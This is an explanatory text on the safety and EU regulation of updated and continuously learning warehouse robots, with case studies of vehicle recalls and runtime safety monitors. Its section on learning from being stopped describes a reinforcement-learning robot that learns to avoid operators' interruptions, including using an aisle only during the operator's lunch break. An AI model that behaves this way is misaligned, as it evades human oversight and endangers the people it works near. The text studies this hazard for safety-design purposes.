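Staged release works best against frequent faults. Suppose a fault occurs once in every 100 hours of a robot's operation, and the maker needs 12 operating hours to notice it and halt the release. If only 20 robots have the update, the fault occurs two or three times before the halt, compared with about 60 times if the whole fleet has it.

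The first stage will probably miss a fault that occurs once in 10,000 hours, which would then occur about six times a week across the fleet. A fault that occurs once in a million hours would affect the fleet three times a year, and no practical trial would find it. For such faults, the maker has to rely on analysis, deliberate tests and a separate safeguard such as the scanner.

A first stage without a late stop is therefore weak evidence. After 1,440 hours, the true rate of late stops could still be as high as one in 480 hours, at 95% confidence. The maker learns more by also counting less serious but more common events. Suppose that under release 7, once every 100 hours, the scanner had to stop the robot for a person the detector had missed. At that rate, the maker would expect about 14 such stops in the trial. If it counts 28, release 8 is almost certainly worse, because chance alone would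 produce that many only about once in 1,000 trials.

The maker should decide before the trial which events will halt it. It should halt after the first late stop, because a pause delays the trial by a few days while continuing could injure someone. One late stop does not prove that release 8 is worse. If release 7 brakes late once in 10,000 hours, a release that is no worse would still have a 13% chance of at least one late stop during the trial. Needless stops are only a nuisance, so the maker can wait until release 8 is clearly worse before halting for them.

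The choice of robots also matters, because twenty robots in one quiet, well-lit hall will not reveal a fault that occurs only on ramps or during the Christmas rush.

### Cruise and Tesla

Under American law, correcting a safety defect in vehicles counts as a recall even if they download the fix as a software update. The manufacturer has to describe the defect and the remedy to NHTSA, which publishes the report.

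On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so the car pulled over, dragging her about 6 m. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles for an update meant to keep them stationary after such a collision.

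Cruise estimated that, without the update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven only about five million miles without a human driver, so a staged release would almost certainly have missed the fault. Ordinary driving also could not have shown within a reasonable time that the update worked. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, the company halted its driverless service nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Driverless operation therefore provided no useful evidence that the update helped.

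Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian. In 2024, the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reporting. A regulator that relies on companies' own reports needs other sources to check them against.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million vehicles, nearly all those it had sold in the United States. Its Autosteer function keeps a car in its lane while the driver supervises. NHTSA had concluded that Autosteer's controls were not enough to prevent misuse by inattentive drivers. Tesla's update made the warnings more prominent, added checks on the driver's attention and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings.

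In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether this remedy was adequate. Tesla had reported 20 crashes in updated vehicles, and the agency's own preliminary tests had raised concerns. Some of the changes took effect only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse them. The 20 crashes show the update did not completely solve the problem, but telling whether crashes became rarer would also require the distance driven with Autosteer before and after the update. The inquiry was still open in 2025.

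### Waymo

The robotaxi company Waymo has issued seven recalls since 2024:

| Recall | Fault | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Misjudged the path of a towed pickup truck | 444 | Software update |
| June 2024 | Hit a utility pole | 672 | Software and map update |
| May 2025 | Hit gates, chains and similar barriers | 1,212 | Software update |
| December 2025 | Drove past stopped school buses | More than 3,000 | Software update on 17 November 2025 |
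| May 2026 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | 3,791 | Limits on operation; final remedy in development in May |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Freeway driving halted; final remedy in development |
| November 2026 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 | Software update completed on 6 November |

In July 2025, after the company's recalls, NHTSA closed an investigation into collisions with gates, chains and similar objects. The closure suggests that the agency was satisfied, but it does not measure how much the updates helped.

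There is more evidence on Waymo's school-bus recall because people outside the company kept counting violations. Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for a school bus with flashing lights, then drove on before the lights went off. Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), states that all affected vehicles had received the new software, which Waymo could ensure because it owns them all. Waymo believed the update made its cars better than human drivers in this situation, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents in November 2025, after Waymo said it had updated the software.

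A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, because most of the known incidents had occurred after the company said the remedy was complete. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging but weak evidence of improvement, because schools close in summer and police can issue a citation only if a camera or a witness catches the car. Waymo could provide stronger evidence by publishing how many stopped school buses its cars encountered before and after each update, and how many they passed illegally.

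The crash reports can also miss violations like these. A car that passes a school bus without touching anything has not crashed, so Waymo did not have to include the incident. The school district's records covered these violations.

Waymo first responded to flooding by restricting where its cars could drive. ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026) reports that on 20 April 2026, an empty car entered a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. The same day, Waymo began using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars out of conditions where they were more likely to encounter flooded, higher-speed roads, according to NHTSA's recall report (2026). Four days later, it decided to issue the recall.

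Waymo also stopped driving on freeways across the United States in November, after California barred its cars from them. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. Restrictions reduce a company's business, but they take effect quickly and are easier to verify than a software fix, since a car that stays off freeways cannot enter a closed freeway lane.

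The recall for police hand signals followed a collision involving a car that had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the recall covered the entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Waymo finished the update less than two weeks before filing the recall, too recently for public data to show whether the update worked.

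### The lack of data on other robots

Nobody could compile a similar history for warehouse robots, because no public register lists their accidents by maker, software version and hours of operation. American employers must report deaths at work to OSHA within eight hours, and amputations and hospital admissions within 24 hours. These reports describe the injury but need not identify a robot's software. For a study published in 2023, Larry Layne had to search descriptions of fatal accidents for keywords, and found 41 robot-related deaths in the United States between 1992 and 2017. Calculating a death rate would also require the number of hours the robots worked, which is not available.

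Under Article 6 of the European Union's Machinery Regulation, member states must send the Commission data on accidents and serious "close calls" every five years, mainly for the riskier categories of machines in Annex I. The first set was due by 20 July 2025, so the next is due in 2030. The Commission may later prescribe a common method to make the national data comparable. The article does not require anyone to publish the data.

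Surgical robots are a partial exception, because the US Food and Drug Administration publishes reports of malfunctions and injuries. A 2016 study of these reports counted more than 10,000 events between 2000 and 2013, including 144 deaths. But hospitals and manufacturers do not report every event, and a report does not prove that the robot caused the harm.

A warehouse that wants to compare makers therefore has to ask each one for its own figures. The most useful are the numbers of injuries, people the machine failed to detect, and failed stops for each software version, along with the hours that version has run.

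### Liability for updates and learning

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive lets a person injured by a defective product claim compensation without proving that the maker was negligent. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. An injured warehouse picker can claim under the directive, but the warehouse cannot claim for a broken shelf, because the directive excludes property used only for professional purposes.

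Under the 1985 rules, a maker could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. The new directive removes this defence if the defect results from something still under the maker's control, such as a software update or the lack of an update needed for safety. The ability to supply updates counts as control. If, in 2029, software release 8 makes a robot sold in 2027 brake too late, the maker cannot argue in its defence that the robot was safe when sold.

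According to the recitals, the maker is not liable for a missing update if it supplied one and the owner did not install it. The maker should therefore keep proof of when it offered each safety update and whether the warehouse postponed it.

Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. According to the recitals, a maker who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes. The maker of a robot with a learning route planner could not avoid liability merely because the planner learned the harmful behaviour in the customer's aisles. The maker may still have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under the maker's control, though member states can restrict this defence.

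A court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence and must presume that the product was defective if the maker fails to do so. An injured person normally has three years to sue, but machinery law requires the decision record to be kept for only one year. The maker should therefore preserve the relevant data as soon as anyone reports an injury.

### When the maker ends support

The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, which can be long after the maker has stopped issuing updates. Suppose support for the example robot ends after eight years and someone exploits a new flaw in the ninth. The Product Liability Directive does not itself oblige the maker to provide updates. But a maker that could still supply them arguably retains control of the product, so it may still be liable after support ends, though courts have yet to decide this.

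EU law does not require the warehouse to switch off an unsupported robot, but under workplace safety law the employer must still keep it safe, which becomes harder as new vulnerabilities appear. The employer can isolate the fleet from the internet and lower its top speed. Isolation does not fix a fault in the detector, so the warehouse may eventually have to retire the robots while their motors and brakes still work.

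For products it fully covers, the Cyber Resilience Act requires the maker to display a notice when support ends, where technically feasible. A company that is closing down and can no longer meet its duties must inform the authorities and, as far as possible, its users before it closes. The Act's recitals encourage, but do not require, makers to release the source code when support ends, either to the public or to a company that will continue to fix vulnerabilities.

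A machine that depends on its maker's servers can stop working. In December 2024, the American company Embodied announced that it was closing and that its children's robot Moxie would stop working because it relied on an online service. The company later offered software that let owners run a replacement service themselves.

Machinery law could have a similar effect on the example fleet, because it prohibits the robots from operating without an active supervisory function. If the supervisor's screen depends on the maker's servers and the maker shuts those servers down, all 500 robots have to stop.

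A buyer can use the purchase contract to prepare for the maker closing. The contract can require a version of the supervisor's software that runs on the warehouse's own computers. It can also require an independent party to hold the source code, build tools and enough signing keys to approve an update, and to release them if the maker closes. Without the keys, even a competent repair company could not install a fix, because the robots would reject it as they would an attacker's file.

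## Where continued learning conflicts with the rules

Someone at the maker writes, tests and signs each software update before the example robot receives it. With continued learning, the robot changes its own parameters or rules while it works, and nobody tests or signs the result. EU machinery law allows this within limits, but its procedures for approving, recording and reversing changes are mostly written for changes made by people.

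### What EU law requires of machines that learn

In the recitals of the Machinery Regulation, EU legislators anticipated machinery that works on defined tasks in structured environments but can learn new actions there and become more autonomous. The annexes set conditions for this.

The maker's risk assessment must include hazards from the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour, if they are foreseeable at the time of sale. The maker of the example robot has to consider what 500 route planners may have learned after a year. They might all come to route their robots mainly through the widest aisle, where most of the pickers work, or react to the same traffic jam by sending their robots into the same side aisle.

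Under Section 1.2.1 of Annex III to the European Union's regulation, the maker sets the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, and the clause expressly includes the learning phase. The more sensible reading is that learning must leave the safeguards intact. A strict reading of "could" would stop any mobile robot from learning, because every new route eventually leads past someone. Under the more sensible reading, the planner may learn new routes as long as the scanner's zone and the speed limits at blind corners stay fixed. A person detector that triggers the protective stop has much less room to learn, because almost any change to its parameters could make it miss someone.

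Machines with self-evolving behaviour that are designed for varying levels of autonomy must also stay within their "defined task and movement space". It must be possible to correct them at all times so that they remain inherently safe, and they must keep the one-year record of safety decisions. The maker defines the movement space and, for the example robot, could choose the whole hall except the loading bay. If the planner finds a shortcut through the loading bay, a fixed part of the control system has to keep the robot out.

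A notified body must assess a robot's self-evolving safety function, but it examines only the embedded learning system, not the whole robot, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026). The certificate is valid for at most five years.

| Duty | Planner that learns in use | Frozen detector that triggers the protective stop |
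|---|---|---|
| Assess hazards from intended evolution | Applies | Disputed, though the maker must assess foreseen updates |
| Prevent dangerous changes to settings or rules | Applies | Applies |
| Stay within the task and movement space | Applies | Disputed |
| Use a notified body | Only if the planner performs a safety function | Disputed |

### Does "self-evolving" include frozen models?

Most machine-learning components in use today are frozen, meaning they no longer learn. The rule on notified bodies could therefore cover nearly all learned safety functions or hardly any, depending on what "self-evolving" means.

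In slides for a talk, Osborne Clarke (2026) takes the narrow view and lists fully trained systems among those the provisions do not cover. This fits the ordinary meaning of the words, because a frozen detector does not evolve by itself. It also fits recital 55, which excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving" from the rule. The drafting history supports this view too, since the Commission's 2021 proposal would have required a notified body to assess all software that ensures safety functions, including AI systems, and the legislators chose narrower wording. If every trained model were self-evolving, the term would also add nothing to "machine learning", which appears in the same entry.

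The testing company Intertek (2025) argues for the broad view because it considers learned behaviour hard to predict, whether the system learned before or after the sale. Intertek sells assessments of AI systems and does not name the expert interpretations it relies on, but the recitals give it some support. The European Union justifies third-party assessment by citing data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity, and a frozen detector is at least data-dependent and opaque. DGUV Forum (2025), the magazine of the German accident insurers, adds that classical methods cannot rigorously prove an AI system safe. Tiny changes in conditions can make such a system seem unpredictable from outside, even though it is deterministic at its core.

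Recital 55 is also unclear about the frozen detector. It describes the excluded software as incapable of learning and "programmed only to execute certain automated functions". The frozen detector meets the first condition because it cannot learn, but arguably not the second, because nobody programmed its rules. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)202* (2021) does not settle the matter. One concern it records is whether makers can fully assess machine learning before sale, which is difficult for a frozen detector and harder for one that will keep changing.

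A court would probably start with the text, which fits the narrow reading better. But the broad reading better fits the reasons for the rule, and the narrow one would leave the category almost empty for now because few companies sell safety functions that learn in use.

The dispute matters most to makers who build a detector into their own robots. A company that sells a person detector separately as a protective device may need a notified body under either reading, because Part B of the European Union's Annex I lists devices that detect people. The company cannot assess a machine-learned detector without a notified body until harmonised standards fully cover it.

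Official guidance has not resolved the question. The Commission's expert group approved a guide chapter on control systems in November 2026, but IBF Solutions reports that it covers only two points of section 1.2.1, those on outside influences and the update log, and so leaves out the clauses on learning. The chapter on AI safety functions is unfinished, and the European Commission confirmed to the expert group in April that it will not be binding. The notified bodies' sheets list the disputed entries only by number, without specifying whether those entries include frozen models.

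### Do other regulators exclude continued learning?

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency comes closest to banning continued learning. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that are frozen when the agency approves them and excludes learning in operation. An applicant whose system learns in flight therefore has no guidance to follow, although the exclusion is not a legal ban. In late 2025 the agency proposed formal specifications based on this work, so applicants should check the current text.

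DGUV Test, the testing and certification arm of the German accident insurers, is less strict. One of its principles is that continuously learning systems must not dangerously influence safety functions. Like the Machinery Regulation, this would let the example robot's planner learn if the scanner stays independent of it.

The AI Act expressly allows high-risk systems to continue learning. Article 15 requires their makers to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Article 43 does not treat a change as substantial if the maker determined it in advance and documented it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, lists Article 15, but not Article 43, among the AI Act provisions that machinery law must reflect by August 2028. Makers of learning machines will therefore still depend on the vaguer exception for planned changes in machinery law.

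### The approval describes an earlier version

Suppose the example robot's detector adjusts its parameters every night, using the day's images. The maker's test results describe the detector only as it was before the first night. If each nightly change has a one in 1,000 chance of making the detector dangerously worse, the chance that this happens to a particular robot within a year is:

1 − 0.999^365 ≈ 31%

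Across 500 robots, the maker should expect about 180 harmful changes a year. If it instead sent out six releases a year, each with the same risk as one robot's nightly update, the chance of a harmful release that year would be about 0.6%, although it would affect all 500 robots. The maker can also spend weeks testing a release, which it cannot do for every robot every night.

The law has no workable procedure for these changes. If the detector has a certificate, the duty to tell the notified body about changes, taken literally, could require a report every night for each robot.

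The definition of substantial modification does not help much either. A maker that planned for the robot to learn will argue that it planned the resulting changes, even though it did not know what they would be. If a learned change did count as substantial, the duty to reassess the robot would fall on "the person that carries out the substantial modification", in the words of the European Union's recitals. A robot that modifies itself is not a person, so the maker who designed it to learn seems the obvious candidate, but the maker could argue that the duty belongs to the warehouse that switched learning on.

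### The version number no longer identifies the behaviour

Machinery law requires software to be identified, and a version number is enough if the software is frozen. Two robots that keep learning, however, may both report release 8 while their planners choose different routes from the same starting point. A hash of each robot's current parameters would identify its state exactly, but an inspector could not tell from the hash how the robot behaves.

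The five-year log has a similar gap. It covers "uploaded" versions of safety software, but changes the machine learns on its own are not uploaded. A separate duty to collect evidence of modifications to the installed software may cover these changes, but it could produce too many entries to be usable. A robot that makes 20 deliveries an hour and adjusts its planner after each one would add 120,000 entries a year.

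Separate learning also weakens the evidence from the fleet. The maker can add up the fleet's three million hours a year only if all 500 robots behave identically. If every robot has its own detector, the maker has only 6,000 hours of evidence a year for each one. If a detector has no dangerous failures in that time, the maker can claim with 95% confidence that it fails dangerously less than once in 2,000 hours, but only if the detector stayed the same all year. A trial on 20 robots is also weak evidence about the other 480.

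Continued learning also makes accidents harder to investigate. If one robot in a fleet of 500 injures someone on Tuesday and keeps learning, the version of the planner that chose its route may no longer exist by Friday. Even if the robot saved a copy, the maker would have to find out which of the other 499 robots had learned the same behavior.

### A rollback restores too much or too little

Suppose the maker withdraws release 8 after two weeks because robots brake late for people carrying large boxes. During those weeks, the warehouse moved some shelves, and robot 217's planner learned to slow down before a new blind corner. The planner also learned to prefer a route through the packing area, because the faulty detector rarely slowed the robot there.

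If the maker restores the planner from two weeks ago, the robot loses what it learned about the blind corner, but with the current planner it will keep choosing the packing area, where people carry boxes all day. Both lessons are in the same set of parameters, so engineers cannot simply delete one and keep the other. The current planner has also adapted to the new detector, and the maker may never have tested it with the old detector.

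Sometimes the older version is more dangerous. Suppose the brakes have worn and slow the robot at only 2.0 m/s² instead of 2.5 m/s², and the planner has learned to brake earlier when it approaches a shelf. The braking distance from full speed has grown from 0.45 m to 0.56 m, so a restored factory planner would start braking 11 cm too late.

The duty to keep the machine correctable at all times does not specify which version to restore. A maker could meet the literal wording by offering a factory reset, even when the reset increases the risk. If the robots share what they learn, resetting one may achieve nothing, because it can relearn the same behaviour from the others.

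### The robot learns from being stopped

Some planners use reinforcement learning, in which the machine tries different actions, receives a score for the results and comes to prefer the actions with the highest scores. Suppose the example robot earns 10 points for a delivery through a fast aisle and 8 through a slow one. Pickers often kneel in the fast aisle, so an operator interrupts half of the trips there, and an interrupted trip earns only 4 points. The average for the fast aisle is:

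0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7

The robot learns to take the slow aisle because 7 is less than 8. It would learn this whenever the operator interrupts more than one trip in three.

The robot now stays away from the pickers because it has learned that an operator stops it in their aisle, not because it has learned that people are in danger there. If the operator is away for a few weeks, occasional trips through this fast aisle earn 10 points again, and the robot goes back to using it while the pickers are still kneeling there. A planner that also chooses when to travel could learn to use the aisle only during the operator's lunch break.

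In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong examined which learning algorithms avoid this problem. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates their definition of safe interruptibility. An interruption temporarily replaces the machine's policy (its way of choosing actions) with another, such as braking and waiting. The machine is safely interruptible if it still learns a policy that would, in the long run, be optimal without interruptions.

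Whether the example robot meets this definition depends on how it calculates the value of entering the fast aisle. Suppose that halfway along the aisle, driving on leads to 10 points and stopping leads to 4, and that the operator forces the robot to stop there on half of its trips.

Q-learning, a common algorithm, calculates the value of each action as if the machine will take the best available action next. The best action at the halfway point is to drive on, so entering the fast aisle is worth 10 points however often the operator intervenes, and the robot continues to prefer that aisle. Sarsa, a related algorithm, uses the action that the machine actually takes next. It averages the 10 and the 4 to get 7, so the robot learns to avoid the aisle. Orseau and Armstrong showed that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions, and that a modified version of Sarsa can be too.

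Q-learning has this advantage only if the robot records the stop as a separate action that someone forced on it. If the planner treats the entire trip as one action and records a score of 4, Q-learning also averages the results and arrives at 7. A reviewer therefore needs to know both which algorithm the maker uses and how the maker records interruptions.

The result also applies only after unlimited experience, so the robot may still avoid the aisle during its first months. The robot must keep trying every action in every situation, which a maker is unlikely to allow near people. The usual proofs for Q-learning also assume a table with a separate value for each action in each situation, and they do not carry over to large neural networks.

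The machine also needs enough uninterrupted experience. If the operator stopped every trip through the fast aisle, the robot would never discover that a full trip earns 10 points. In the theory, interruptions therefore take effect with a probability that starts below 100% and approaches it over time. A robot trained this way would ignore some stop orders while it learns, which machinery law forbids, so a maker could use the scheme in simulation but not in a warehouse.

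In a fleet, stopping one robot can also affect what another learns. If an operator stops robot 218 in the fast aisle, robot 217 has to wait behind it. If such delays reduce robot 217's score from 10 to 5 on half of its trips, its average falls to 7.5, and it learns to avoid the aisle even with Q-learning. Nobody forced an action on robot 217, so its learning algorithm treats the delay as ordinary traffic.

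Safe interruptibility also has a drawback. With half of its trips interrupted, a robot that keeps choosing the fast aisle actually earns 7 points on average, one fewer than in the slow aisle. It also keeps driving towards the kneeling pickers and depends on the operator and the scanner each time. The maker may want the robot to learn from the operator that this aisle is a bad choice without learning to avoid the operator, but the scores alone cannot separate these two lessons.

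### What is missing for humanoids

Most humanoid robots still run frozen models. The survey *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, September 2026) argues that such robots will have to keep learning because their tasks, surroundings and bodies change over years of use. Under its definition, an update counts as self-evolution only if it draws on the robot's own experience, lasts, and comes from a mechanism that lets the robot start changes itself. A detector that the maker retrains in its laboratory would not qualify. Some researchers use this narrow definition, but it has no legal force.

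The survey finds two major gaps in existing safeguards. The first is that current systems do not explicitly prevent an update from weakening an ability that matters for safety. An average score can hide such a loss. Suppose 2% of the people the example robot meets are crouching, and its detector misses 0.2% of people in any posture. After a month of learning, it misses 0.1% of those standing but 2% of those crouching. Its overall miss rate has fallen from 0.20% to about 0.14%, but it is now ten times as likely to miss a crouching person.

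The second gap concerns a humanoid's internal model of its own body, which the robot has to update as sensors drift, joints wear out and technicians replace parts. Nguyen and colleagues find that existing safeguards largely overlook these updates. A humanoid that misjudges the strength of a new knee joint may fall, even if a certifier has carefully checked the software that plans its steps.

They also found no standard benchmark for robots that keep changing. They propose measuring how fast a robot adapts, how much it forgets, what resources the transition uses and how often its safety gets worse. These measures have no agreed pass marks, so a notified body could not yet use them to approve or reject a robot.

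According to the survey, developers increasingly check updates with world models instead of human supervisors. World models are learned models that predict the consequences of an action. Using them makes frequent updates practical, but the certifier then needs evidence that the world model is reliable, and testing it raises many of the same problems as testing the detector.

### Which conflicts better wording could remove

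The Commission could resolve some of these conflicts without a new law. The European Union's regulation lets it add and withdraw categories in Annex I by delegated act, so it could replace the two disputed entries with ones that expressly include or exclude frozen models. When it adds the AI requirements to Annex III, it could extend the log to learned changes and specify what a correction must achieve. Settling who is responsible for a robot that modifies itself probably requires the Parliament and the Council to amend the regulation, because the rules on responsibility are in its articles.

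Clearer wording would still leave the maker without test results for a planner that did not exist during testing. This lack of evidence seems to be the deeper problem, because the aviation agency also limited its guidance to frozen models even though it was writing for a different law. A rule can require the robot to save every learned state, but engineers would still have to separate the useful lessons from the harmful ones. A rule can also require the robot to obey every stop order, but how those stops affect its later behaviour depends on the algorithm and the scores.

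The problem with banning changes that "could" lead to hazardous situations is partly one of wording. Legislators could replace the word with a maximum acceptable risk, which would end the argument that the rules forbid a mobile robot from ever learning. The maker would still have to show, before selling the robot, that nothing the robot might learn would raise the risk above that maximum.

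## Letting a machine learn within approved limits

A maker cannot test behaviour that its robots have not yet learned, but it can limit what learning may change. It can move the learning back to the laboratory, let the robot adjust only a few settings within fixed limits, or put an unchanging monitor between the learner and the motors. It can also ask a regulator to approve a described range of changes in advance. Makers can combine these approaches, each of which removes some of the conflicts between continued learning and the rules.

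### Retraining in the laboratory

The simplest approach is to release only frozen models, which do not learn while in use. The maker retrains the model on recordings from the fleet and then releases a new version. Tesla and Waymo improve their driving software in roughly this way.

Every robot with release 9 then has the same detector, so the approval and version number match the software that is actually running. Rollback also becomes easier. If the detector in release 9 has learned one harmful behaviour along with several useful ones, the maker can restore release 8 immediately. It can then retrain the detector without the recordings that caused the harmful behaviour, if it can find them.

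The conflict over human stops partly remains. If operators interrupted half of the trips through a fast aisle, a planner that trains on those records can learn to avoid the aisle, just as it would if it trained in the warehouse. But an engineer sees the data first and can mark the interrupted trips, then either leave them out or keep them because pickers kneel in that aisle.

The main drawback is delay. Suppose the maker collects recordings for two months at a time and then needs three weeks for training and tests. A recording of a new situation waits a month on average until the collection closes, so the fleet benefits about seven weeks after a robot first encounters that situation. One model also has to suit every warehouse. The maker could train a separate detector for each of 20 sites, but if each detector needs 3,000 unseen encounters without a miss to support its safety target, the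 tests require 60,000 encounters.

If Intertek's broad reading of "self-evolving" is correct, the maker of a frozen model may still need a notified body.

### Learning only a few settings

For decades, car engine controllers have learned, within fixed limits, how much to correct the fuel supply as parts age. The controller turns on a warning light when the correction reaches its limit.

In a similar way, the example robot could learn its cruising speed (0.8 to 1.5 m/s), its waiting time at crossings (1 to 5 s) and its distance from the shelves (0.3 to 0.6 m). A part of the software that the learner cannot change rejects any value outside these limits.

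The maker has to show that every permitted combination of settings is safe. If the risk only rises or only falls as each setting increases, the worst case has every setting at one end of its range, so three settings require 2³ = 8 tests. Ten settings require 1,024 and 20 require more than a million. A neural network with millions of parameters has far too many combinations to test this way, and the maker could learn little about what it does from limits on its individual parameters.

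When a robot can adjust only three settings, the maker can test their whole range before the sale. The release number and the three values identify how the robot behaves, and a technician can reset one value without losing the others. If operators often interrupt the robot, it may still learn to reduce its cruising speed, but it cannot learn to avoid an aisle, because its route is not one of the three settings.

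The limits reduce performance when a value outside them would be better. If a 60 m aisle is empty at night and the robot could safely travel at 1.8 m/s, the limit of 1.5 m/s makes the trip take 40 s instead of 33 s.

Some settings need a limit in only one direction. A robot could learn that its brakes have become weaker, and slow down earlier, but never that they are stronger than in the maker's tests. If it learns a wrong value, it loses time but does not endanger anyone.

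The robot also has to store learned values safely. Under section 1.2.6 of the European Union's machinery annex, a power or network failure must not change a machine's parameters in an uncontrolled and dangerous way. If the power fails while the robot is saving a value, it should recognise the damaged entry and load a cautious default. The factory value may not be cautious enough if the brakes have worn.

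### A monitor between the learner and the motors

The learner can propose any action, and a runtime monitor checks each one before it reaches the motors. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example of the principle, because its advanced flight controller has a simpler backup that uses the proven control rules of the older 747.

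A Simplex system has a complex controller, a simple controller that engineers can fully verify, and a decision module that chooses between them. In the example robot, the learned route planner is the complex controller. The simple one only brakes, at 2.5 m/s². The system repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The planner proposes a speed.
2. The decision module calculates whether the simple controller could still stop the robot in time if the robot drove at that speed until the next check.
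3. If it could, the planner's command goes to the motors.
4. If it could not, the simple controller takes over and brakes.
5. The planner regains control once there is enough clear space again, plus a margin that keeps control from switching back and forth.

The second step uses the separation formula for a person walking towards the robot. Suppose the scanner finds 1.36 m of clear space and the planner proposes 1.4 m/s. That speed requires 1.89 m, so the monitor rejects it. At 1.0 m/s, the robot needs exactly 1.36 m, so 1.0 m/s is the limit. A strict Simplex system would brake, while a less strict version would lower the speed to 1.0 m/s and let the robot continue.

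| Proposed speed | Clear space needed | With 0.95 m of allowances |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.79 m | 1.74 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 1.36 m | 2.31 m |
| 1.4 m/s | 1.89 m | 2.84 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 2.03 m | 2.98 m |

Including the allowances for reach and measurement error cuts the permitted speed at 1.36 m of clear space to about 0.1 m/s. The monitor also assumes that anyone ahead might turn and walk towards the robot, so behind a picker who stays 2 m in front, the robot can drive at no more than 0.74 m/s, about half its top speed.

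The monitor must be fast because the 0.2 s reaction time in the formula has to include the wait for its next check. If the monitor adds 0.1 s to that time, the speed limit for a distance of 1.36 m falls from 1.0 to 0.8 m/s.

The monitor also has to treat space that it cannot see as occupied, so that the robot slows down before blind corners.

With such a monitor, the approval no longer depends on what the planner has learned about speed, so the maker has to show only that the monitor, its sensors and the brakes work. An inspector can use the monitor's version number to determine which speeds the robot could not have chosen, but not why it took a particular route. Restoring an old planner is also safer, because the monitor's limits stay in place. But the monitor does not separate the planner's useful lessons from its harmful ones, and each intervention gives the planner another interruption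 to learn from. The planner might learn to avoid an aisle, for example, because plastic wrap often triggers the monitor there.

The arrangement may also spare the maker a notified body for the planner, because the fixed monitor performs the safety function instead.

Versions of this approach are in everyday use. Many driverless trucks have laser scanners that monitor a longer zone at higher speeds and stop the truck even if its navigation software commands it to keep moving. Since 2014, the US Air Force has equipped F-16 fighters with a system that applies the same principle to a human pilot instead of a learned controller, taking over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

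### Shielding

A Simplex monitor for speed needs only one formula. Other rules require the robot to plan further ahead. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues described a method for such rules in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018):

1. Engineers write each rule in a precise logical form, for example "never stop in front of the emergency exit".
2. They build a simplified model of the warehouse that includes everything people and other robots might do.
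3. A program works backwards from the forbidden situations. It marks every situation in which the robot could no longer be sure of avoiding them, whatever it did.
4. While the robot works, the shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked situation. It can give the planner a list of permitted actions in advance, or replace a forbidden action after the planner has chosen it.

Suppose the emergency exit opens onto a 4 m stretch of the example robot's route. If another robot blocks the route just past this stretch, the example robot has to stop in front of the exit. The shield therefore lets it enter the stretch only when the space beyond is free and no other robot can move into that space first.

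If people can step out anywhere, the program will show that no strategy can guarantee the rule, because the robot might have to stop for someone halfway across. The maker must then rank the rules, with not hitting people at the top. A major benefit of the method is that it reveals conflicts between rules before the robot is sold.

The disadvantage of a shield is the amount of calculation it requires. One robot with 1,000 possible positions and ten speeds has 10,000 situations, two such robots have 100 million, and three have a trillion. Engineers therefore use coarse models, which can make the shield block safe actions. The guarantee also covers only what the model contains. If the model includes only people walking, the guarantee does not hold when they run. Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields only on simulated tasks.

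### When the monitor's own sensor learns

The example monitor measures the clear space with the scanner. Suppose the maker instead uses the learned person detector and lets it keep learning. After a month, the detector no longer recognises crouching people, so it reports 3 m of clear space when a picker is crouching 1.36 m ahead. The monitor correctly calculates that 3 m is enough for 1.5 m/s and logs no error. The robot hits the picker at full speed, with 340 joules of energy.

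The guarantee therefore depends on the accuracy of the monitor's measurements. If learning raises the detector's miss rate from one person in 1,000 to one in 100, the danger to people grows tenfold even though nobody has changed the monitor. The same problem arises if the monitor uses a learned estimate of braking performance.

One solution is to let the learned detector reduce the measured distance but never increase it. The monitor uses the smaller of the scanner's and the detector's distances. If the scanner measures 3 m and the detector detects a person at 2 m, the monitor uses 2 m. If the detector gets worse, it can slow the robot needlessly or fail to help, but it cannot make the robot drive faster than the scanner allows.

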